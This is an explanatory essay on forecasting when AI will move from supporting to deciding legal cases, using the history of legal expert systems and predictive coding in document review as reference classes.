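# Forecasting AI Adoption in Adjudication from Past Waves of Legal Automation

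## What adjudication is and how its automation can be forecast

Adjudication means deciding a particular dispute or claim by applying law to facts. Courts do it when they settle lawsuits and criminal charges, and government agencies do it when they grant or refuse benefits, licences and visas. Arbitrators, who are private decision-makers, do it when two parties agree to use them instead of a court. Since the 1970s, programmers have offered these bodies software for parts of the work. Some programs reason from legal rules, sort documents or score people for risk. The most recent are large language models, AI models trained on text that can read a case file and draft reasons. The history of earlier legal software is one of the few sources of evidence for forecasting how soon such software will go from helping people decide cases to deciding them.

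### The parts of a decision

Suppose a tenant moves out, the landlord keeps the $1,200 deposit because of a mark on the floor, and the tenant sues. The judge has to find the facts, including whether the mark predates the tenancy and how bad it is, and then apply the law to them. If a statute lets landlords deduct for damage but not for ordinary wear, the judge has to decide which of the two a faded patch of floorboard is. The judge gives reasons for the judgment, which binds both parties. If the tenant wins and the landlord does not pay, court officers can seize money or goods. The losing side can usually ask a higher court to look for errors.

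Reasons and appeals depend on each other. Under Rule 52 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010) reprints, a federal judge who tries a case without a jury must set out findings of fact and state conclusions of law separately. An appeal court can then tell whether the judge misread the statute or simply disbelieved a witness. It will usually correct a misreading freely and leave the view of the witness alone unless it is plainly wrong. (Juries are the large exception: they mostly return a verdict with no reasons at all.)

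In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the American legal theorist Lon Fuller (1978) emphasized instead what the parties get to do. He defined adjudication by an institution's guarantee that the people affected can present proofs and reasoned arguments to someone obliged to consider them. A judge at a livestock fair makes impartial rulings but does not adjudicate in this sense, because cattle owners have no right to argue their case. Because litigants take part only by arguing, the decision must meet a standard of reason that people don't apply to votes or bargains. Fuller also thought adjudication was unsuited to some problems. If courts set all wages and prices, a rise in the price of aluminium would change the proper price of dozens of other materials, and no hearing could give everyone affected a meaningful say. He called such problems polycentric, or many-centred, and considered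 this a matter of degree, since almost every ruling has some side effects.

Fuller had human institutions in mind, but his test also applies to software. A program that predicted the outcomes of deposit cases from the parties' postcodes might be right nine times in ten, but it would not adjudicate in Fuller's sense, because nothing the tenant argued could change the result. A program that uses the tenant's photographs and arguments is harder to rule out as an adjudicator.

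American administrative law uses a wider definition. The National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how federal agencies act, defines adjudication as an agency's process for formulating an order, and an order as a final disposition in any matter other than rule making. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal Protections for Administrative Adjudicators* describes adjudication more plainly as resolving how a statute or regulation applies to a particular case. By this definition, an official who checks a form against an income limit is adjudicating, even if nobody argues anything. The history of automation needs the wider definition because claims decided by checking a form against a threshold are the easiest to automate.

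### Courts, agencies and arbitrators

The three differ a good deal in who appoints the decision-maker and who can reverse the decision. In the United States, the President nominates federal judges, the Senate confirms them, and they serve for life. Many American states elect their judges instead, and much of continental Europe recruits them into a career service. In all these systems a higher court can reverse a judge's decision, while a government department that loses a case can only appeal, like any other party.

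An administrative law judge presides over formal hearings at a US agency and works within the agency whose rules are at issue. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), Congress has given the power to appoint these judges to the heads of departments and agencies, who cannot delegate it to their staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Judges* (2010) explains that the agency may adopt or reverse a judge's decision. If neither party appeals and the agency does not take up the case itself, the judge's decision becomes the agency's own. Federal courts become involved only after the agency has decided. Most agency decisions are made without this formal process, but the law presumes that courts can review those too, and an applicant normally has a right to know the reasons for a refusal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Informal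 Administrative Adjudication*. Federal agencies have at least 1,900 administrative law judges and more than 10,000 other adjudicators, and handle the vast majority of federal adjudication, according to *Saving Agency Adjudication* in the Texas Law Review.

Arbitrators get their authority from a contract. The parties choose the arbitrator or an institution that will choose one for them. Courts enforce the resulting award, and in most countries they will set it aside only on narrow grounds, such as that the arbitrator was corrupt or partial, denied one side a fair hearing, or decided something the parties had never submitted. An award usually stands despite ordinary mistakes about the facts or the law.

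A company selling software therefore needs approval from different people in courts, agencies and arbitration. In a court, the legislature or the judges who write the rules of procedure have to agree, and a constitution may prevent it. An agency head may be able to install the software without asking anyone, if the statute allows it. In arbitration, the main requirement is the consent of the two parties, though a court must still be willing to enforce the result.

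### Decision support and the deciding role

Decision support is software output that a human decision-maker may use or ignore. For example, a program might read the file in the deposit case and draft a judgment for the judge in the tenant's favour. The judge can sign the draft, rewrite it or throw it away, and the tenant has no judgment until the judge signs one.

A system has a deciding role when its output takes effect unless a person steps in to change it. Suppose a benefits office runs a program that compares each claimant's declared income with the legal limit and sends a refusal to everyone above it. The refusal counts as the office's decision from the date on the letter. A claimant can appeal and an official can correct the record, but otherwise the refusal stands.

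Decision-support tools vary in how much they can influence a judgment. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a guidance page on the EU's AI Act, classifies court software on this basis. Programs that transcribe hearings or assign cases to judges by workload fall outside the Act's high-risk category, while a program that drafts the reasoning or the outcome is high-risk even for small claims. A program that only labels incoming claims as contract or inheritance cases is exempt, but it loses the exemption if it also recommends, on more than technical grounds, whether the court should accept the case. All of these tools still only support decisions. The EU AI Act's *Recital 61* (2024) sets the upper limit by allowing AI to support judges but requiring that the final decision remain "a human-driven activity".

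The distinction is less clear when a judge signs every draft unread, because the judge keeps the formal power to decide but no longer uses it. Lawyers call this delegation, meaning that someone hands over a judgment the law requires them to exercise personally, and courts can quash decisions because of it. But a signature looks the same whether the judge thought for an hour or four seconds. How often people change the output, and how long they spend on it, are therefore better evidence of who is deciding than the signature is.

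### Four milestones

In a hypothetical court of 100 judges, 60 have an AI drafting program on their computers, 20 open it in an ordinary week, and none issues a draft without reading it. Someone could accurately report the court's AI adoption as 60%, 20% or zero.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish adoption from invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention is the development of new AI methods, and innovation is the making of products from them. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows. They also stress that having access to a tool is different from using it, and that the amount of use matters. The scheme fits firms and consumers, who can mostly decide what software to buy. It fits courts less well, because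 a judge who likes a program may have no power to put it to use.

Four dates are worth recording for any legal technology. The first is when a working system first does the legal task on real or realistic cases, well enough for a specialist to check the answers. The second is when somebody with authority over the proceeding, such as a legislature, a court, an agency head or an arbitral institution, officially permits its use. The third is when people begin to use it routinely in ordinary cases, without having to justify the choice each time. The fourth is when the system takes a deciding role.

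These events need not happen in that order. Lawyers can use a tool for years before any judge rules on it, and a legislature can authorise automated decisions before anyone has built the program. A blank entry can mean that a legislature refused to let the software decide, or that nobody ever wanted it to. Only a refusal is evidence of resistance.

Forecasters also need to name the milestone so that nobody can dispute the outcome afterwards. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that forecasters tend to get this clarity by picking narrow skills, such as exam performance, which reveal little about whether AI will replace a professional. The four dates are a compromise between clarity and relevance. Anyone can look up when a rule took effect, but deciding when use became routine takes judgment and often surveys. Still, a reader who sees a published prediction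 of "AI judges" can at least ask which of the four dates it refers to.

### Forecasting from a reference class

A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to estimate a new one. The idea goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) separated singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it. One result is the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. A plan can go wrong in many ways that are each unlikely, and the chance that at least one will happen may be substantial, but planners who consider the details one at a time overlook it. The remedy is to ask how long similar projects usually take.

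Bent Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) divides the method into three steps. The forecaster picks a class of past projects broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution.

In a hypothetical example, a company has a working program that decides parking appeals and expects official permission in two years. A forecaster finds ten comparable earlier programs. Eight won permission, after 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14 and 20 years, and two never did. Two of the ten received permission within five years and seven within fifteen, so the starting estimate is a 20% chance of permission within five years and 70% within fifteen. The median wait is ten years if the two failures are counted as longer than any success.

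The company may of course know something about its own program. Kahneman and Tversky's correction gives that knowledge a limited weight:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (specific estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between estimates of this kind and what later happened. It can be roughly estimated from how often the forecaster could pick, from two programs, the one that would win permission sooner. If that is 65% of the time, ρ is about 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3. Two programs that never won permission have no waiting time to average, so the midpoint can stand in for the average, and the corrected estimate is 10 + 0.3 × (2 − 10) = 7.6 years. The company's inside knowledge has therefore lowered the forecast by 2.4 years. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range of likely outcomes is multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), which is about 0.95 here, so the new program's date remains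 nearly as uncertain as the dates in the class.

In 1977 Kahneman and Tversky called their procedures suggestions that nobody had yet systematically evaluated. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* cites later experiments by Kahneman and others that found the method more accurate than conventional forecasting. But a proper version needs a lot of data. The paper's reference class for British road projects held 172 finished roads. Legal automation has only a handful of documented waves, so a percentage drawn from them would be falsely precise, but they can still be compared. One can date each wave at the same four milestones, note who withheld permission and on what ground, and see which delays recur.

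The main weakness of the method is that a new technology may lack the feature that slowed the old ones down. If earlier programs spread slowly because specialists had to write out every legal rule by hand, a forecast based on those delays would predict adoption too late for a model that learns from text. But if they spread slowly because no statute allowed a program to issue a judgment, even a far better program would face the same delay. We can't tell which explanation is right from the adoption dates alone, because they fit both.

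Choosing a different reference class helps only partly. Collins's *The outside view* quotes an example from a 2003 article by Dan Lovallo and Kahneman, in which a manager plans a chemical plant with a new processing technology. Other kinds of plants that also used new technology may be a better guide than plants that make the same chemical, though the latter are the more obvious comparison. A forecaster of AI in the courts could similarly look to older legal software, language models in other professions, or new technologies that needed a regulator's consent, and could get a different answer from each.

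Kahneman and Tversky anticipated a related complaint, that the method will almost never predict an outcome beyond anything yet seen. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many ordinary ones exceptional. That is persuasive for a publisher making predictions about hundreds of novels, but less so for someone forecasting a single technology, who cannot average out the errors.

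The remaining step is to identify the causes of the delay and check whether each still operates. Three of them are legal rules, which better software does not automatically remove. Liability rules determine who pays or answers for a wrong decision, and so who will risk letting a machine decide. Admissibility rules determine whether a court may consider a piece of evidence, including a program's output. Professional rules determine who may provide legal services, and so whether a company without a lawyer's licence can sell software that does a lawyer's work.

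Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, start from what clients pay and also identify professional rules as a bottleneck. Their other two bottlenecks are that opposing sides may cancel out each other's gains when both buy better tools, and that judges can read and decide only so fast. The limit on judges' speed applies as long as a person has to review each case. A system with a deciding role would avoid that limit, but the human review would be lost.

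## Legal expert systems, 1970s to 1990s

An expert system is a program that reasons from handwritten rules, taken from a statute or from interviews with a specialist. The idea of using one for legal work dates from 1970, when the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the lawyer Thomas Headrick published an article on whether computers could reason about law. By 1990 researchers had written programs about citizenship, corporate tax, contracts, time limits and sentencing, but few lawyers used any of them. The programs were simple enough to follow by hand, which makes it easier to tell the faults of the software from the lack of a market for it.

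### One section of the British Nationality Act

Section 1(1) of the *British Nationality Act 1981* determines who is a British citizen by birth. Someone born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect qualifies if, at the time of the birth, either parent is a British citizen or is "settled" in the country. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated this section and most of the rest of the Act into Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of if-then rules. Slightly simplified, their version of section 1(1) comes to three rules:

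1. X becomes a British citizen on date D *if* X was born in the UK on D, *and* D is 1 January 1983 or later, *and* X has a qualifying parent on D.
2. X has a qualifying parent on D *if* P is a parent of X *and* P is a British citizen on D.
3. X has a qualifying parent on D *if* P is a parent of X *and* P is settled in the UK on D.

X, P and D are blanks that the program fills with names and dates. Two further rules define mothers and fathers as parents, because the program has no general knowledge.

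The paper includes a session about a boy called Peter. The user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984, and the program works backwards from that conclusion. It looks for a rule that would establish the conclusion, then tries to establish each of the rule's conditions, prompting the user whenever no rule or stored fact supplies the answer. The user enters Peter's birth in the UK on 3 May 1983, which meets the first two conditions of rule 1. Rule 2 requires a parent, so the program prompts for the father's name, and the user enters William, born in the UK on 1 March 1952.

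The program must now establish William's own citizenship. He was born too early for section 1(1), so the program tries other routes and succeeds with section 11(1). Under that section, a citizen of the old "United Kingdom and Colonies" with a right to live in Britain became a British citizen on 1 January 1983. The user confirms that William met both conditions the day before. He was therefore a citizen when Peter was born, which satisfies rule 2, and rule 1 is satisfied too. Peter has not died, renounced his citizenship or lost it, so the program displays "yes". If the user types "how", it lists the rules and facts that led to the answer, with section numbers. That list resembles what Rule 52 requires of a federal judge, except that the user supplied all the findings.

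Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the British Nationality Act's 73 pages into a logic program in July and August 1983, without legal help. By December the part on acquiring citizenship, about 150 of some 500 rules, ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. In January 1984 the Imperial College London group showed the program to Home Office officials who had worked on drafting the Act. The officials pointed out that such a program could help people draft legislation. The group never intended to build a full working system and tested the program on only a limited number of real and invented people. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program* (2022), an assessment by a research group on law and computing, classes it as a proof of concept.

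### Where the rules run out

Suppose William had been a foreign national, so that Peter's claim depended on rule 3. Section 50 of the Act defines "settled" as being ordinarily resident in the UK with no time limit on one's stay under immigration law. Any time limit would be a matter of record, but ordinary residence is harder to determine. If William kept a flat in Leeds but had spent fourteen of the previous twenty months working in Lisbon, the Act gives no number that would decide whether he was ordinarily resident in the UK.

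Lawyers call this problem open texture. A word has a core of clear uses and an uncertain edge, and nobody can list in advance every case at the edge. A programmer can extract a rule of thumb from earlier court decisions, but Popple (1990) pointed out in *Legal Expert Systems* that the new rule will probably contain more open-textured words. Sergot and colleagues took the simplest approach, assuming that a vague condition holds and stating that assumption in the answer. In William's case, the output would be that Peter is a citizen if William was ordinarily resident, which is correct but leaves the user to decide the only point in dispute.

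Exceptions are easier to write as rules, but they take a lot of work. The Act as passed treated a man as the father of his legitimate children only, and another section made a child legitimate if the parents later married. Peter might therefore have had no legal father in May 1983 and gained one the following year. The programmers had to change "P is a parent of X" to "P is a parent of X on date D" in every rule that mentioned a parent.

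A section on abandoned babies caused a subtler error. The law presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK was born there to a qualifying parent, unless someone shows the contrary. To evaluate "not", Prolog uses a shortcut called negation as failure, which treats anything the program cannot prove as false. This works for most exceptions, because a person normally falls under the general rule if no exception can be shown to apply. It gives the wrong result for a foundling because nobody knows who the parents are, so the program cannot prove that they qualify and concludes that they do not. The program counts this as showing the contrary and denies citizenship to the child the section protects. The programmers got round this by having the user enter, once both parents had been identified, whether either of them qualified. They also noticed that the Act made no provision for parents who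 turned up later and did not qualify.

The program had no rules for weighing evidence about contested facts. If an official suspected that Peter was born in Dublin and brought to Britain a week later, the case would depend on a birth certificate, a midwife's memory and perhaps a ferry ticket. The program prompted the user for the place of birth, so whoever typed the answer in effect decided the case.

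### TAXMAN and the Latent Damage System

In the early 1970s, L. Thorne McCarty, an American law professor, began TAXMAN, a program that classified corporate reorganizations for tax purposes. He described it in the Harvard Law Review in 1977. Kluwer Tax Blog's *The Marriage of Artificial Intelligence and Tax Law* (2019) counts it among the earliest and best-known projects in the field. When one company takes over another in exchange for shares, the shareholders may owe tax immediately or only later, depending on whether the deal fits a definition in the US tax code. TAXMAN stored the facts of a deal as simple relations, such as which company issued which shares and who owned them, and applied rules to determine the deal's tax category.

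McCarty deliberately chose corporate tax law for TAXMAN, although most lawyers find the subject forbidding. In *Some Requirements for a Computer-Based Legal Consultant*, McCarty (1980) argued that the cases law students start with, such as assaults and simple contracts, are the hardest for a computer because they draw on everything people know about injuries, intentions and ordinary conversation, whereas corporate tax law is built from abstractions that lawyers have already defined. Robert Moles, an Australia-based scholar quoted by Popple, replied that "corporation", "security" and "dividend" are themselves products of legal analysis. On this view, TAXMAN's users did much of the legal work before typing anything. The objection has some force, but it matters less when both sides agree that something is a share.

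McCarty's second version, TAXMAN II, dealt with concepts that change as lawyers argue about them. It drew on US Supreme Court cases of the 1920s and 1930s about the meaning of taxable income. A typical dispute was whether shareholders had received income when a company gave them extra shares in proportion to those they already held. The taxpayer would compare the new shares to a rise in the value of the old ones, which was not taxed, and the government would compare them to a cash dividend, which was. McCarty represented a concept as a prototype, or standard example, and a series of permitted changes that led from it to the case at hand. The project had no practical users. In *judicial expert systems*, a message to an online discussion group, McCarty (1984) explained that the aim was to explore theory and that a large practical system for lawyers was not the present goal.

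The Latent Damage System was a commercial program that worked out how long a claimant has to sue over damage that stays hidden, for example when a builder lays bad foundations and cracks appear nine years later. Phillip Capper, a lawyer and former programmer, supplied the legal expertise, and Richard Susskind, who had written a doctorate on expert systems in law, helped turn it into rules. In English negligence law, a 1986 statute gave such a claimant six years from the damage or, if later, three years from when the claimant could reasonably have known of it, with a cut-off fifteen years after the negligent act. Contract claims followed different rules, and the courts had added further rules through case law.

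In 1988, Butterworths advertised *Latent Damage Law*, a hardback book with two floppy disks, for £64.50. It required an IBM PC with at least 640 kilobytes of memory and was intended for lawyers who did not specialise in the subject. Neither Susskind's 1990 survey of the field nor Philip Leith's later history gives the number of people who bought or used it.

### Reasoning from precedents

In common-law countries, much of the law consists of earlier decisions that later courts have to follow or distinguish, meaning explain why the new case is different. Several researchers therefore built programs that worked from cases. Anne Gardner's program, finished as a Stanford thesis in 1984, tried to determine whether an exchange of offers and replies had produced a contract. It was supposed to answer the easy questions and flag the hard ones, which she defined as those on which competent lawyers would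 disagree. Users had to enter the facts in a formal language close to computer code. In *Critical note—artificial intelligence and legal reasoning*, a review of her book based on the thesis, Susskind thought this requirement ruled out ordinary users and doubted that the method would extend to larger areas of law.

FINDER, which the Australian lawyer Alan Tyree and colleagues described in 1988, dealt with disputes over who owns a lost object that somebody else finds. As Popple explains, an expert chose the leading cases and the features that mattered, and the program calculated each feature's weight from how much it varied among the cases. Given a new dispute, it found the most similar precedent and the most similar one with the opposite result, and listed how each differed from the new facts. A lawyer for either side could use this comparison, since the opponent would probably rely on the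 second precedent.

HYPO, by Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley, generated arguments for both sides in disputes over trade secrets. It could cite a precedent for the plaintiff, distinguish it for the defendant and answer with a counterexample. Later researchers put this kind of reasoning into logic, as Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues (2012), in *A history of AI and Law in 50 papers*, recount. They turned each precedent into two conflicting rules and a ranking:

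- factors for the plaintiff → the plaintiff wins
- factors for the defendant → the defendant wins
- if the plaintiff won, the first rule outranks the second, and otherwise the reverse

If a later plaintiff has all the factors that helped the earlier one, and the defendant has no new factors in its favor, the precedent decides the case. If the defendant does have a new factor, the result is open to argument.

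These programs used small collections of cases because people had to read every case and record its factors. According to Bench-Capon, in *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law*, HYPO had fewer than 30 cases, CATO (a successor designed for teaching) had 148, and IBP (which predicted outcomes) had 186. The programs' users were mostly researchers and students. Gardner later listed several programs that combined rules with cases, among them GREBE, CABARET and TAXMAN II. Popple proposed applying statutory rules until they reached a vague term and then searching for the closest precedents.

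Nearly all of this work aimed at decision support. An exception was the American law professor Anthony D'Amato's 1977 proposal for a computer judge, which Popple summarises. The computer would give each case a number between −1 and 1, with a positive number meaning victory for the plaintiff. Human judges would review only the close cases, perhaps those between −0.05 and 0.05, and the computer would decide the rest. In 1990 Popple noted that nobody had built a machine able to pass judgment in any substantial area of law.

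### Where the approach survived

In *Artificial Intelligence, Expert Systems and Law* (1990), Susskind counted about 30 sustained projects worldwide between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Commercial work had begun around 1985, and by 1990 returns were low except for document assembly in the United States. A document assembly program stores a template with conditions attached to its paragraphs, asks the user questions and prints a finished contract or court form. A legal aid office in Cook County, Illinois, was preparing divorce complaints this way in the 1970s.

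The approach also survived in government offices. According to Bench-Capon and colleagues, a mid-1980s project took two months to code 90% of the roughly 600 pages of legislation behind Supplementary Benefit, a British welfare payment, but nobody evaluated the result. The company Softlaw developed the same key ideas into a commercial product that linked each rule to the wording of the statute and put tools for applying legislation on the web. After several changes of ownership, the product went to Oracle, which was selling it to governments around the world by 2012. Household tax software works on a similar principle. The user answers questions about income and children, and the program applies thresholds and rates that staff have coded and update every year.

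Agencies had reason to want such programs because their officials made huge numbers of similar decisions and got many wrong. Bench-Capon cites a British parliamentary committee that put the error rate in one disability benefit at 50%, and Dutch experiments that suggested more than 20% was typical for a general welfare benefit. A British program for forecasting retirement pensions, described in a 1988 conference paper, greatly reduced the error rate. Its forecasts only gave claimants information, but some agencies later let similar programs issue decisions.

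The dates can be set against the four milestones:

| Program | Working system | Official permission | Routine use | Deciding role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Nationality Act program | December 1983, in part | Not sought | No | No |
| TAXMAN | By 1977 | Not sought | No | No |
| Latent Damage System | 1988 | Not needed for a lawyer's own use | No figures | No |
| CASE, for magistrates' sentencing | By 1990, as a demonstration | None | No | No |
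| Softlaw's tools for agencies | By 1991 | A matter for each agency | By 2012, in many governments | A matter for each agency |

No program meant for courts or private lawyers demonstrably got past the first column. The agency tools went from a working system to widespread routine use in at most about twenty years, and probably much less, since 2012 is only when the history was published.

### Why the rest stalled

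Some of the causes were technical. Vague terms and contested facts limited what a program could finish without a lawyer. Extracting and updating the rules took a lot of work, although Sergot and colleagues observed that a statute took less than a specialist's unwritten judgment. Even so, once their program had hundreds of rules, it was largely a matter of luck whether a small amendment was easy to add. In a talk reported in Legal IT Insider's *AI*, Burkhard Schafer, a professor of computational legal theory at Edinburgh, said that transferring staff's knowledge to the machine usually took so long that the technology or the business had moved on. He added that when Parliament then changed a rule, the academics had left and nobody in the organization could edit the code.

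Susskind listed several obstacles to legal expert systems, including a shortage of people trained in both law and computing, a lack of suitable software tools, and the difficulty of testing whether a program's knowledge was accurate. He also noted that an expert has to spend long periods with the programmer that could otherwise go to paying clients. Firms that charged by the hour had another reason for caution, because a program that saves time also reduces the bill. Susskind expected them to charge by the task instead, which would require them to change their business model to use the software.

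Demand was weak even where a program worked. *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010) gives two examples. Mycin, a medical program that many legal developers took as their model, could help choose antibiotics in the small area it covered, but doctors on the wards did not use it. Its developer thought this was largely because doctors decide for themselves how to do their jobs. CASE, a program by the lawyer David Bainbridge to guide magistrates through sentencing rules, never went beyond a demonstration. Leith thinks magistrates did not find the technical law difficult and did not want a program to structure their discretion.

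Uncertainty about liability discouraged sales too. In 1990 no court had decided who would pay if an expert system gave bad legal advice, and Susskind thought this made developers reluctant to build full systems. Leith adds that fear of being sued quickly ended hopes of selling legal advice programs to the public, which would have been the largest market.

Official use of CASE in a courtroom would also have required the consent of a legislature or the judges, and governments have always found it hard to tell judges how to sentence. But neither Leith nor Susskind records a court or legislature rejecting one of these systems, so the empty cells in the table mostly show that nobody sought approval.

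It is hard to say exactly how much each cause mattered, because the programs that survived in agencies had both clear rules and a buyer with the power to install the programs. Mycin and the Latent Damage System show that a working program was not enough to secure adoption. The history of CASE suggests the same, though less firmly, because a demonstration may hide faults that daily use would expose.

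### Leith's critique and Susskind's defence

Leith started a doctorate on expert systems in about 1981 but later turned against them. His 1986 article *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* attacked the Imperial College group, and The Guardian covered the dispute. Public funding made it matter more, since the Alvey Programme, a British government research scheme, spent £200 million on advanced computing as a whole and supported work of this kind.

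Leith argues that the developers wrongly assumed law had a core of agreed meaning that a programmer could write down, when lawyers in fact work by setting one reading of the law and the evidence against another. He and a colleague interviewed barristers, who valued knowledge of procedure and of the particular judge above knowledge of legal rules. One said that the success of almost every case depends on the judge. Leith finds it absurd to imagine two litigants presenting a judge with printouts from rival expert systems.

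Susskind's position was narrower than the one Leith attacks. In his 1987 book he concluded that legal philosophy raised no obstacle to rule-based systems of limited scope, and in 1990 he spelled out the limits: the user should be a lawyer or someone with legal knowledge, the program should assist an expert without replacing one, and it should handle only problems that legal rules can solve. He thought the commercial opportunity lay in "clear cases of the expert domain", questions that are easy for a specialist but almost impossible for a general lawyer, such as the hidden-damage time limit.

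The main issue is how many legal questions have clear answers. Leith's interviews with barristers are limited evidence on this, because barristers mostly see disputes that two sides have thought worth fighting, not clear cases such as the citizenship of someone born in Leeds to two British citizens. His picture of rival printouts is also unfair to the nationality program, whose developers said they had not tried to simulate legal reasoning in general. His claims about users are better supported. Susskind reported a general expectation that the 1990s would bring substantial business benefits from AI, but by 2000, according to Leith, most people in the field had replaced the name "legal expert system" with the more modest "decision support system". Susskind had also warned that organizations might not accept programs that worked, a possibility he thought enthusiasts often overlooked.

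The computer scientist Richard Ennals wrote in his review *Expert systems in law* that Leith had misread the aims of the logic programmers but was right that they knew too little law. Ennals had worked under the head of the Imperial College group, which makes his agreement with Leith on this point somewhat more credible.

### What language models change

Language models remove much of the labour that made expert systems expensive. A model can read the statute, so nobody has to write out the rules, and when Parliament amends a section the user can supply the new text. Users can enter facts as ordinary letters and witness statements, whereas Gardner's program needed a formal notation. The software also no longer has to stop at open texture. Given William's flat in Leeds and his months in Lisbon, a model can set out the arguments on both sides and suggest which is stronger. Experiments are needed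 to measure how often its suggestions match those of judges.

Some older doubts about machine learning in law have also weakened. Around 2019 Bench-Capon argued that hand-built systems would remain the best support for legal decisions, because programs that learned from past cases needed large datasets, gave poor explanations and seemed stuck at about 80% accuracy in predicting outcomes, while hand-built ones often exceeded 90%. He was describing programs that sorted cases by word patterns. The explanation from one of them, trained on human rights judgments, was a list of frequent words that included "court", "January" and "applicant". A language model can work from a single statute and a few precedents and write its reasons in prose.

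His other objections still apply. Past decisions contain errors and prejudices that a model can learn from its training text, and a court sometimes has to make a new rule that no study of old cases would predict. The reasons a rule-based program prints are also the actual steps by which it reached the answer, so an official can check each one against the Act. A language model's written reasons may be persuasive without accurately describing how it reached the result. One remedy is to have a model draft the if-then rules, a lawyer check them and an ordinary program run them, which keeps the steps traceable and saves most of the coding.

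Contested facts remain difficult for a different reason. A model can find a contradiction between the midwife's statement and the ferry ticket, which no program of the 1980s could do. But it has only the documents in the file, and it cannot order a witness to attend or a hospital to produce its records unless the law gives it that power. The questions of liability and authority also remain. If a model concluded today that Peter was a British citizen, the government would still have to decide his passport application.

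## Predictive coding in document review

Predictive coding is machine learning that ranks documents by relevance, using examples that lawyers have labelled. Unlike expert systems, it doesn't need people to write out its rules. Lawyers also call it technology-assisted review, or TAR, a slightly wider term that includes some methods without machine learning. In February 2012 a federal judge in New York approved the use of predictive coding in a lawsuit, apparently the first judge to do so.

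The software is used in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents. Until the 1990s, teams of lawyers spent months reading paper files in warehouses, according to a history in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026). Email then made the collections too large to read. *Technology-Assisted Review* (Burns and Morton, 2014) quotes a brief from a 2012 Virginia case in which a defendant with about two million documents estimated that reading them once would take 20,000 hours and cost $2 million.

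### How lawyers train the software

Suppose a carmaker faces a lawsuit over faulty brakes and holds 10,000 emails that might be relevant. A senior lawyer reads a few hundred and labels each one relevant or irrelevant. A program called a classifier uses these labels to give each word a weight. "Caliper" might get a positive weight because it appears mostly in relevant emails, and "birthday" a negative one. The program scores every email, including the thousands nobody has read, by adding up the weights of its words, then ranks the emails by score. An email provider's spam filter works in much the same way.

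The lawyer then reads and labels another batch, and the program recalculates its weights. After several rounds, the new labels stop changing the ranking much, and the legal team picks a cut-off score. Lawyers usually read the emails above the cut-off before handing them over, and leave the ones below it unread. They then read a random sample of the unread emails to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed.

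*10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review* (Guruli, 2026) describes two versions of predictive coding. In the older one, specialists train the program on a sample and then apply it once to everything else. In the newer one, the program keeps sending reviewers the emails it scores highest and learns from each label, so training and review happen together.

### Recall and precision

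Recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds. Precision is the share of the documents it finds that are relevant. Say that 1,000 of the carmaker's 10,000 emails are relevant, and that the software puts 1,200 emails above the cut-off, of which 800 are relevant:

- recall = 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80%
- precision = 800 ÷ 1,200 = 67%

A lower cut-off would raise recall and usually reduce precision, because a larger share of the extra emails would be irrelevant. Researchers often combine recall and precision in a score called F1, which is 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision), or 73% here. F1 is always closer to the lower of the two, so a search needs both to be high to score well.

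The carmaker's lawyers know from reading 1,200 emails that 800 are relevant, but to estimate the total number of relevant emails they have to sample the 8,800 they haven't read. If they draw 440 of those at random and find 10 relevant ones, they can estimate that the unread emails include 10 ÷ 440 × 8,800 = 200 relevant ones. Estimated recall is then 800 ÷ (800 + 200), or 80%. With only ten relevant emails in the sample, the estimate is imprecise, and another sample might have contained six or fifteen. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 100 to about 360 missed emails, which puts recall between about 69% and 89%.

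The elusion rate is the share of unread documents that are relevant. It is 2.3% in this example, but the rate can be low even when the software misses most of the relevant documents. If the software had flagged only 150 emails, 100 of them relevant, and missed 200 relevant ones, the elusion rate would be about 2% and recall would be 33%.

### What people miss

David Blair and M. E. Maron published the best-known test of lawyers' own searches in 1985. Experienced legal searchers looked for documents answering 51 requests in a collection of about 40,000 related to an accident on Bay Area Rapid Transit, the San Francisco area's rail system. They could rewrite their queries as often as they liked and were supposed to continue until they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. They believed they had done so, but their average recall was 20%.

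*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) puts precision in Blair and Maron's study at 79%. That probably explains the searchers' confidence, because most of the documents they saw were relevant and they never saw the relevant ones they had missed. Blair and Maron thought the searchers would have done no better even if they had known how much was missing. Gerard Salton, a leading researcher on search, disagreed and argued that broader queries or a ranked list would have found more, with some loss of precision. Predictive coding is in effect a more elaborate version of Salton's ranked list.

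Keyword searches miss relevant documents because the person searching has to guess other people's vocabulary. An engineer may always write "the incident" and never "accident". Keyword searches also return too many documents. In the 2012 New York case, the word "training" alone matched 165,208 emails.

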